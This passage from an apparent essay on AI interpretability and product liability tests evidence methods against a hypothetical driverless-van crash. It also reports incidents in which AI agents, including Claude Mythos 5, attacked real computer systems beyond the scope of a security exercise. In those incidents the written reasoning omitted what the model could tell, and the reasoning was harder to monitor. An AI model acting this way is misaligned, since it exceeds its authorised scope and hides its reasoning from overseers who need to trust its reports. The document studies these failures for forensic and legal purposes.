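A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, better than chance, which of 300 sentences from film reviews were favourable. Suppose the van's probe is right 91 per cent of the time, and the same kind of probe is right 84 per cent of the time on a copy of the network with random weights. Most of the van probe's accuracy then has nothing to do with what the network learned. Searching many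 neurons can also produce false findings. If an expert tests 10,000 of them for a link with pedestrians and accepts any result that chance would produce 5 per cent of the time, about 500 will pass by luck.

Researchers also look for concepts that they did not choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations, x, as a sum of a few fixed patterns, d:

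x ≈ Σ f · d

The number f is the strength of each pattern, and at any moment it is zero for nearly all patterns. Researchers call the patterns features and label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. A "pedestrian" feature that stayed at zero as the van approached would be interesting evidence. But sparse autoencoders also find features that seem meaningful in networks with random weights, and the features they find in trained networks often fail to generalise.

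It takes almost no effort to make a copy of the van's network with random weights, so a judge could reasonably expect any expert who uses these methods to have tried them on one. If the methods produced the same explanation for both networks, the expert would have learned nothing about the van.

### Attribution graphs

A more ambitious method traces how features affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the original neurons. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with arrows for their effects on one another, and removed the features that contributed little. They then tested the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original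 model.

In their introductory example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state first, although the graph also showed a shortcut that bypassed this step. An equivalent finding about the van might be that the bags activated a feature for bushes, and that suppressing this feature made the van brake in time.

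Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Failing to find an explanation is different from finding a false one, so the remaining three-quarters is not an error rate. To measure an error rate, researchers would need many cases in which they already knew the true mechanism, and few such cases exist for large networks. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis until an experiment on the original model supports it.

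The replacement model also reproduces the original imperfectly, leaving errors that its creators cannot interpret. It takes the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one part of the input to another, as given. In the van case, that could leave unexplained why so little information about the woman reached the part of the network that controls the brakes, which is the most important thing to explain.

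### Whether single neurons are understandable

Researchers built replacement models because they thought the original neurons were unreadable. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026 several groups challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that an explanation built from neurons needs no more parts than one built from autoencoder features, so they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

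In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. Cammarata examined an open language model and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. On this count, roughly 90 per cent had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern networks, and thinks many apparently unrelated jobs grow out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

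The next month, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In one of the companion's tests, switching off the weakest 92 per cent of certain neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

Later in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported work from an Anthropic fellowship that supports part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The same neuron can still serve different purposes on different occasions. For example, one neuron promoted the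 name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

The main reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But because the largest model has far more neurons, the number needed was still about twenty times higher. An expert would therefore have more to explain in a larger model, even if each neuron were clear.

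If Cammarata is right, the biggest benefit in court would be that both sides' experts could inspect the same parts of the actual network. At present each might train a separate replacement model, and the lawyers would argue about whose was more faithful to the network. The opposing expert could also check a label by looking at what activates the neuron. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90 per cent figure depends on where one sets the thresholds, so nobody should present that figure to a judge as a 10 per cent error rate. An expert who knew what every neuron did would still have to show which ones delayed the braking. In states that require general acceptance, a lawyer could defeat such testimony for now by showing that recent papers disagree.

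### Tracing behaviour to training data

The woman's hardest claim is that poor training caused her injury, and training-data attribution addresses it directly. The classic method, the influence function, estimates how each training example affected a particular output:

influence of z on the crash ≈ ∇L(crash)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is one training recording and L is the network's error. Each ∇L lists the small weight changes that would alter that error fastest, and H describes how the total training penalty curves as the weights change. A large positive result means giving z more importance in training would have reduced the network's error in the crash scene. An expert could rank every recording this way and might find that the most harmful ones showed drivers passing close to parked bicycles.

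Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method to modern neural networks in 2017, and researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion weights in 2023. An expert can test its accuracy by removing some recordings, retraining the network and comparing the result with the prediction. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that, by this test, the estimates were fairly good for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. MAGIC, a newer method that Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, closely predicts the results of retraining for a single training run with its random choices held fixed. It therefore does not measure how much retrained networks vary when those choices change. The expert would need the developer's data, code and training settings as well as the weights.

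The method is also less suited to some complaints, including the woman's. It ranks existing recordings, but she says the developer collected too few. An expert could instead estimate the effect of increasing the importance factor, w, for the dusk recordings the developer did have. That estimate is reliable only for small increases, so it would not be reliable for a tenfold increase.

Even a developer can struggle to find where a model's fault came from. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions had said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series to find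 where this biased reasoning came from. It found examples in training transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on. It could not identify a single root cause, but adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced the problem. A plaintiff could use that kind of result to propose an alternative design without knowing the fault's origin.

### A model's own written reasoning

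Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. A plaintiff can obtain this text without access to the model's weights, and any juror can read it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete such reasoning is. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The absence of an influence from an agent's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it did not affect the agent's action.

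Newer models' reasoning may be harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored.

A court should avoid Anthropic's mistake of relying on what a model writes to establish what it believed. When Anthropic first disclosed three of the break-ins in July 2026, it used the models' written reasoning to explain that they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It later withdrew this explanation for Mythos 5 after showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas the model had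 clearly written this in its original reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also paused the run and asked the model whether its actions might be doing real harm. It acknowledged that they might 13 per cent of the time in ordinary replies and 27 per cent of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note.

Written reasoning can, however, help cause an agent's actions even when it omits other causes. In another of the incidents, a research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It stopped every time when the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, and never when the inserted sentence said it was simulated. An expert who wants to rely on a stated reason should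 edit it, rerun the agent and see whether the action changes.

### Driving networks

Researchers into self-driving cars found early on that a network can imitate good driving while relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network whose view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when somebody is in the road. It will then score well on recorded drives but fail to start braking when it controls a car, which makes it more dangerous than a network that can't see the light. The robot arm that learned from the first seconds of its demonstrations to stay idle had a similar fault.

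Causal confusion would make a good courtroom explanation because jurors can understand it and an expert can test it. The expert covers the dashboard light in the recordings and reruns the network. If the network no longer brakes, even though the road is the same, it was relying on the light. The developer could have run the same test before release, so finding this reliance also helps to prove a design defect.

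Jinkyu Kim and John Canny used a version of this test in 2017 on a network that steered from camera images. They mapped the areas of each image that the network gave most weight, masked these one at a time, and discarded any whose removal left the steering unchanged. The masking makes the result worth showing to a jury, because it tests whether each area affected the steering. Some newer end-to-end systems also have internal stages that output the positions of nearby people and vehicles. In the van's case, the output of such a stage might show that the network had placed the woman on the pavement. An expert would need to confirm that the planning stage used that position, because that stage may also receive other signals directly from earlier parts of the network.

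The latest driving models generate written reasons for their actions, such as "slowing for a cyclist ahead". NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, announced in October 2025, generates these reasons before it plans a path. NVIDIA reported that further training improved the consistency between the reasons and the driving by 37 per cent, which implies that they had often failed to match. Even when they match, that doesn't prove a vehicle slowed for the stated reason. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested this by removing information from driving models built on language models. Removing the written reasoning barely affected the quality of the planned paths, while removing data about the vehicle's own motion and route made them much worse. In those models, at least, the written reasons seem to have described the driving more than they caused it.

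### Questioning a program with soid

*"Put the Car on the Stand"* (Judson, Elacqua et al., 2023) presents soid, a tool designed for legal investigations. An investigator starts from the program's log of the critical moment and can ask whether the program took a certain action, whether it might have acted differently if the facts had differed in certain ways, and whether it would have acted the same way whatever the facts were within a given range. The tool works out every path the program could take under those conditions and translates the paths into a logical formula. A solver then proves the answer or, where one exists, produces a specific set of facts as an example or counterexample.

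Judson and colleagues' demonstration uses a simulated crash. A car without the right of way enters a junction because a vehicle approaching from its left is signalling a right turn, but that vehicle goes straight on and the two collide. The researchers trained a sensible version of the car, an impatient one and a malicious one that looks for chances to cause a collision, and all three enter the junction on these facts. The investigator asks whether a different signal might have kept the car still, and the answer is yes only for the sensible version. Asking whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first can then distinguish the impatient version from the malicious one.

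The tool answered each question about the signal in about eight seconds. It took between 138 and 280 seconds when the investigator let the other vehicle's position vary within a range. Those answers covered every position in the range, whereas an expert who ran 1,000 replays from random positions and saw no collision could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the collision rate was below about 0.3 per cent. The tool also examines the whole program, including the code around a trained model. In a second case study, a health-risk system gave a wrong classification because the surrounding software used a correct decision tree incorrectly.

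soid is rigorous, but its role in a product liability case is limited. It handles only programs that always respond the same way to the same input, and its results are reliable only if the log is accurate and the company has handed over the program that was running. Judson and colleagues are mainly interested in purpose, which is irrelevant under strict liability. To prove causation, the woman's expert would have to put the same question to the van's program and to a version without the defect.

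The larger problem is scale. In a common type of network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking them individually, and researchers verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about that size in 2017. Later tools handle much larger networks but usually prove only narrow claims, such as that slight changes to one image will not alter its classification. A van's network may have billions of weights and take in several camera images at once. Judson and colleagues did not demonstrate their approach at that size, and they acknowledge that it trades scalability for proof. For now, soid is best suited to the ordinary code around the network, which plaintiffs have good reasons to attack anyway. Examples of such code include a dusk speed limit and the rule that locked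 George McGee out of Autopilot after three warnings.

### Why sound methods can tell different stories

The methods differ greatly in what an expert could tell a judge about them:

| Method | Evidence about errors | Would a second expert get the same result? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Can look plausible for a random network | Often not, if the settings or image change | Usually weights |
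| Probe or learned feature | Comparison with a random network | Varies with the training data and random seed | Weights |
| Attribution graph | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts; no general error rate | Uncertain, since people choose and group the features | Weights, much computing power |
| Single neurons | Disputed, and dependent on thresholds | Same neurons, but labels may differ | Weights |
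| Training-data attribution | Retraining gives a direct check | Depends on the method and training run | Weights, data, training code |
| Written reasoning | Often omits real influences | Same text, different readings | Logs |
| Rerunning with edited inputs | Depends on the simulator and the edits | Fairly likely with the same set-up | Ability to run the network |
| soid | Proof, if the program and log are right | Yes | The program's code |

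Two competent experts can also disagree without either making a mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies two reasons. Several explanations may fit the same observations equally well, as they often do for probes and attribution maps. The network may also contain several mechanisms that could each have produced the behaviour alone, like the two merging fires. If an expert switches off one, the others compensate and the behaviour stays the same, so the expert may wrongly conclude that that mechanism played no part.

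At the van trial, the woman's expert might strengthen the network's feature for pedestrians in a replay and find that the van stops in time. The expert would conclude that the network failed to recognise her because her bags hid her legs, which suggests a gap in the developer's training data. The developer's expert might strengthen a feature for nearby obstacles of any kind, find that the van also stops, and conclude that a dirty camera had blurred everything in front of it, which suggests the deployer was at fault. Both experiments would have worked, and both experts could honestly describe their methods as tested.

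Changing the scene will usually settle more than studying the features further. The experts can agree to rerun the crash with the camera clean and the bags in place, then with the camera dirty and the bags removed. If the van stops only when the bags are gone, the explanation about legs is much stronger. If it stops after either change, both obstructions were necessary for the crash, and the jury can divide the fault between the companies if it finds each responsible for one obstruction.

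A single result sometimes supports two explanations. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into English paragraphs. When Mythos 5 claimed that its surroundings were simulated, some of these paragraphs described it as "building a justification for continuing." That could be evidence of bad faith, but Anthropic points out that the model was then writing out an argument for continuing, so the tool may simply have described the text. Anthropic also warns that the tool can invent things.

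### A general flaw and a single decision

Interpretability is better at finding a model's general weaknesses than at explaining one past decision. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that examining neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in language models. Most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model appeared only to conceal it. Findings like these could help prove a design defect, or show that a developer's safety measure did not work as claimed. They would not show that the hidden behaviour or knowledge caused a particular injury.

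Numbers can sometimes bridge the gap. Suppose an audit finds that the van's network misses 30 per cent of pedestrians whose legs are hidden at dusk but only 2 per cent of other pedestrians at dusk. If better training would have reduced the higher rate to 2 per cent, the excess fraction is:

(0.30 − 0.02) / 0.30 = 0.93

On those figures, the flaw probably explains why the van failed to detect the woman, even though nobody has traced what happened inside the network that evening. The developer would dispute the assumption about better training and look for ways the crash differed from the audit's scenes, such as the dirty camera.

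Anthropic's assessment helps show what an investigator can establish about a single act, because the company had the weights, the full transcripts and the people who built the models. Even with this access, its evidence from inside Mythos 5 was weak. Of 234 actions in which the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the translation tool's output contained signs that the surroundings were real in 44, or 19 per cent. A separate tool found traces of uncertainty in 11.6 per cent of positions in such passages, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. Anthropic called these results "weakly suggestive" and inconclusive on their own.

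The edited replays were more informative. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 shortly before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. None of the replays stopped without the reminder, compared with 90 per cent when it came immediately before the next action and 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Suppose the owner of a damaged system argued that the agent's software should have repeated the reminder automatically. Since every replay without a reminder continued, the excess fraction equals the share that stopped, which is 0.90 for a reminder before every action and 0.40 for one three turns earlier. Whether causation was more likely than not could therefore depend on which design the plaintiff chose. A defendant could challenge these figures because the replays began partway through the run, covered only what happened next, and relied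 on another model for some of the simulated replies.

Few plaintiffs could repeat such an investigation. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an outside evaluation group, investigate for an initial eight weeks with access to transcripts and to employees allowed to share confidential information. An injured person would have to obtain comparable access through discovery and pay for experts. Methods that work on open models may also need to be adapted for a company's private models, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the companies knows how well the neuron findings carry over to those models.

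Interpretability researchers' priorities are moving closer to what courts need. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic and cited a growing need for forensic investigation of unwanted behaviour.

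Better forensic tools could still draw attention away from a company's own decisions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that official inquiries into the July break-in by OpenAI's agents may provide the company with a defence if they concentrate on what the models did instead of how managers designed and ran the environment. In the van case, a month of testimony about legs, bags and bushes might leave jurors thinking that the crash was an inexplicable failure of machine perception, when the developer could have prevented it with a speed limit.

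## Rules that let a claim succeed without an explanation

The woman hit by the delivery van may never learn why its network braked so late, but some legal rules would still let her recover compensation. American courts can infer a defect from the way a product failed, and plaintiffs used similar reasoning against Toyota's engine software in 2013. Under the European Union's new rules, courts presume a defect in some cases where proving one is too difficult. In Germany and Britain, people injured by a self-driving vehicle can recover compensation without proving that it was defective.

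### The malfunction doctrine

Section 3 of the Third Restatement sets out the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer from an accident that the product was defective when it left the seller. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not result solely from other causes, such as wear or a bad repair. If a new bottle explodes in someone's hand, the plaintiff does not have to specify whether the glass was cracked or designed too thin. JD Supra compares the doctrine to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an older rule that lets juries infer negligence from certain accidents.

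Most malfunction cases concern manufacturing defects, but the Restatement's commentary also covers designs that fail just as plainly, such as a new aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight. A plaintiff suing over a learned policy will usually need to rely on that commentary, because every copy of the policy has the same weights and a flaw is therefore unlikely to be a manufacturing defect.

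According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, courts in every jurisdiction let a plaintiff prove a defect without identifying its type, though some allow this more readily than others. In *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway* (Texas Supreme Court, 2004), Justice Hecht wrote separately that Section 3 of the Restatement "does not accurately restate Texas law", although he accepted that circumstantial evidence could be enough in certain cases. The majority said the section would generally apply only to new or nearly new products, which have had little time for wear or modification. The van's cameras and brakes wear out even though a network's weights do not.

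A claim may fail even when the product obviously malfunctioned. Beglinger (2019) describes a patient whose surgeons stopped using a da Vinci surgical robot during an operation and finished with ordinary instruments. He later suffered daily pain and erectile dysfunction, and sued the robot's maker under the malfunction doctrine. The courts ruled for the company because he had no evidence that the robot's failure, rather than the operation itself, had caused his injuries.

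### Whether the van malfunctioned

Bottles hardly ever explode unless they are defective, but careful drivers do sometimes hit pedestrians. Suppose investigators study 100 collisions between driverless vans and pedestrians and find that a defect caused 30 of them. In most of the others, the pedestrian stepped out too late for any vehicle to stop. A collision with a pedestrian would then not be the kind of accident that ordinarily results from a defect, so the doctrine would not help the woman.

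She could describe the accident more narrowly. Suppose that in 25 of the 100 collisions the van had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least three seconds, and that a defect caused 21 of those. At 40 mph, a van covers about 54 metres in three seconds. An attentive driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would travel 26.9 metres before braking and another 22.9 metres while stopping:

26.9 + 22.9 = 49.8 metres

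That driver would stop about four metres short of her, but the van began to brake hard only when it was 15 metres away. If the logs show that she was in plain view for three seconds, a jury could reasonably infer that something was wrong with the van. If she came into view only 1.5 seconds before the van reached her, the attentive driver would have hit her too, and the inference would fail. The doctrine therefore leads to much the same comparison with a careful driver as Widen and Koopman propose, and the parties would argue about how visible she was at dusk.

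She must also address other possible causes. Her own inattention would reduce her award but would not defeat the inference, because it cannot be the only cause if a working van would have stopped. The dirty camera is a bigger problem because the deployer was responsible for it. However, a replay with clean images could show that the dirt was not the only cause.

The developer could also cite *Black v. DJO Global* (2021), in which, JD Supra reports, the Idaho Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to a known risk that could occur even when the product performed as intended. Every learned policy makes some mistakes, so a developer could disclose an error rate and call each crash a known risk. If courts accepted this argument, the doctrine would hardly ever apply to AI. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the van did what a van is meant to do, including stopping for people in plain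 view, rather than whether its error rate matched the developer's forecast.

A more recent decision, *Coates v. Ford* (Judge Porter, 2026), may be a greater obstacle. Millentine Coates claimed that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off by themselves and made her crash into a hillside in the Virgin Islands. The federal appeals court ruled for Ford on 31 August. According to Law.co's summary, it held that the malfunction doctrine does not apply when the product is still available for inspection. The decision does not bind state courts, but it will interest AI developers because a network's weights normally survive an accident.

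The woman could answer that inspecting a network's weights is unlike inspecting an airbag, because an expert may examine every weight and still not know why the van braked late. But the expert can run the network on the recordings from the crash, so a court that followed *Coates* would probably expect her to try this first. If a company has deleted the version of a language model that caused the harm, nobody can inspect or run it, so the doctrine should be easier to use, which gives developers a reason to keep old weights.

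### Toyota and unintended acceleration

The closest precedent for an unexplained software failure is the litigation over Toyotas that allegedly accelerated by themselves. Recalls in 2009 and 2010 led to many lawsuits, and Toyota settled those over financial losses for about $1.6 billion. Insurance Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013) describes the first of the consolidated federal injury cases to be scheduled for trial. The case concerned Ida St. John, who was hurt when her 2005 Camry crashed in Georgia in 2009.

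On 7 October 2013, Judge James Selna allowed the claims for defective design and failure to warn to go to a jury, although nobody had identified a precise software fault that would open the throttle without the driver's input, or reproduced such an event in testing. He thought jurors could infer from the evidence as a whole that the Camry had kept accelerating even though St. John was braking. He dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligence claims. Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013) notes that Georgia uses the risk-utility test for design defects. The ruling therefore suggests that a plaintiff may not need the consumer expectations test to get an unexplained failure before a jury.

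A state jury in Oklahoma decided a similar case later that month. Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in 2007 when, she said, her 2005 Camry would not slow down. It crashed, badly injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Long skid marks supported Bookout's account that she had tried to stop.

The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had spent many months studying Toyota's source code. He told jurors that the engine computer ran a number of programs called tasks, one of which both controlled the throttle and carried out several safety checks. An error in a single bit of memory could stop that task while the rest of the computer kept running. The throttle could then stay open, and the task's safety checks would have stopped too. Barr's team tested this by stopping the task in Camrys.

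Barr could not show that this had happened in Bookout's car, because such an error would leave no trace, and he did not identify one bug that must have caused the crash. Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal, and it could also cite a 2011 investigation in which NASA engineers found no electronic cause for large unintended accelerations. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, split equally between Bookout and Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

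Two weeks before the Bookout verdict, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Noriko Uno's family that her 2006 Camry was defective because it lacked a brake override, a system that cuts engine power when the driver brakes (Toyota, 2013). The family lost even though it had proposed a specific and easily understood alternative design, while Bookout won without identifying the exact fault.

Bookout's lawyers combined evidence that the software could fail in this way with evidence against the other explanations. A plaintiff could do the same against a learned policy. The woman's expert might show that the van's network misses 30 per cent of pedestrians whose legs are hidden at dusk, then rule out the brakes and the camera. But a car that accelerates against the driver's wishes is clearly defective, so the main dispute in *Bookout* was whether the software or the driver was responsible. In the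 van case, everyone agrees that the network was driving, and the woman must still show that its mistake was a defect.

Barr could also compare Toyota's code with accepted programming standards. No such standards exist for a neural network's individual weights, though they do for the ordinary code around the network. Koopman also testified against Toyota and criticised the safety design of its throttle system.

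These cases also show the danger of inferring a defect from circumstances. Drivers confuse the pedals, usually without realising it, so a sympathetic jury may make a company pay for a driver's error. In the van case, the logs reduce this danger because they record what the vehicle did and when.

### The European Union's revised Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must write a directive's contents into their own laws. This one applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but a correction published in May 2026 changed it.

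The Directive defines software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, or introductory paragraphs, in the Council of the EU's text, courts should consider what the public at large may expect, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The van's developer therefore could not avoid liability by warning the delivery company that the van's vision is poor at dusk. Under the recitals, a manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" should also remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

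Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing. This is a major change in countries where litigants traditionally obtain few documents from their opponents. American discovery is generally broader, but the Directive goes further in letting courts require a company to present its evidence in an easily understandable form. The recitals say that disclosure also includes new documents that a company creates by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. The van's developer might therefore have to produce a readable summary of its dusk tests instead of a million files.

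The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Article 10 eases this burden with five presumptions:

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The developer ignores an order to produce its dusk tests |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | The van lacks a log that the law requires |
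| An obvious malfunction causes the damage in foreseeable use | Defect | The van speeds up towards someone standing in front of it in daylight |
| The claimant has established a defect, and the damage is typical of it | Causation | The van has poor pedestrian detection and hits a pedestrian |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain the late braking, but a defect is the likely cause |

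The presumption for non-disclosure does not depend on the company's intent, unlike the American presumption about lost electronic records. But Article 10 refers to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that never recorded the data, or had already deleted it, may avoid the presumption unless another law required it to keep a log.

The presumption for an obvious malfunction resembles Section 3, and the recitals give an exploding bottle as the example. The presumption would probably not cover the van, for the same reason that Section 3 might not.

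The last presumption is most clearly written with AI in mind. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and they mention cases where proving the causal link would require the claimant to "explain the inner workings of an AI system". Claimants must argue that they face excessive difficulties, but they do not have to prove it or explain the system or how its features make their task harder. Unlike the rule in *Coates*, this presumption remains available when the product has survived and experts have examined it without success.

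The Directive does not define "likely", and how much the presumption helps may depend on the country. German judges must normally have no reasonable doubt about a fact, though they need not be absolutely certain. If replays gave a 71 per cent probability that the alleged defect was necessary for the crash, the woman might fail under that standard but succeed under the presumption. She would already have met the civil standard in an American court. The presumption's "likely" test may add nothing in Ireland, which also decides civil cases on the balance of probabilities. According to Faegre Drinker, a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

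### How a defendant can rebut the presumptions

A defendant can rebut any presumption in Article 10, and can also dispute that the conditions for it are met. The van's developer might argue that the woman's expert could easily have tested the network and so faced no excessive difficulty. It might show that the brakes failed for an unrelated reason, or run a replay in which a van without the alleged defect also hits her. None of these arguments requires the developer to explain its network. The Directive does not specify how strong a rebuttal must be, so national courts will have to decide.

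The developer will find it much harder to rebut a presumption if it can argue only that nobody knows what happened. If neither side can explain the crash, the claimant normally loses, but under the presumption the developer does. This is the Directive's greatest benefit for victims of opaque systems and also the main objection to it. If 100 claimants each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about the defect, and the developer cannot rebut any of the claims, it will pay all 100, including about 40 whose injuries were not caused by a defect. The ordinary American standard produces the same kind of error, so the objection applies to most civil litigation, but it is more serious where "likely" replaces a demanding standard.

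The developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. This development risk defence should rarely succeed, even when a network surprises its makers. If a test with a loaded bicycle at dusk would have revealed the flaw, someone could have discovered it, even if testing every similar scene would have been expensive. Member states can also restrict the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

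Developers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but this defence no longer covers defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within their control.

### Progress in the member states

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules, and many were late. When Reed Smith surveyed all 27 in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had started work but not published a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Finland and Sweden proposed a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" condition. That may conflict with the Directive, which generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

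Germany has since finished implementing the Directive. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. CMS's *Transposition Time* adds that Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, although it is not in the EU.

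A country's delay in adopting the new rules matters because a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive itself against a private company. Until the country adopts them, its courts must apply existing law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as they can. An injured person might eventually claim compensation from a state that failed to adopt the rules in time.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

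The Product Liability Directive does not cover a claim that the van's deployer carelessly ignored the camera alert. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, if the claimant proved the fault and the link was reasonably likely. The woman would have had to prove that the deployer should have cleaned the camera, but not exactly how the dirt affected the network. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, so these claims still depend on each country's rules about fault.

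In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament. The parliament debated the subject later in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, said the EU's AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and does not give an injured person a right to compensation.

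Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly against laws written for particular technologies, on the grounds that legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, that large companies shape the resulting rules to suit themselves, and that general principles of tort and contract adapt better. Herbosch similarly thinks existing liability law is adequate. Dickinson's argument counts against the withdrawn proposal, but much less against the Product Liability Directive, whose presumptions apply to medicines and toasters as well as AI. *Coates* also shows that general principles do not always adapt in the victim's favour.

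### Liability without any defect

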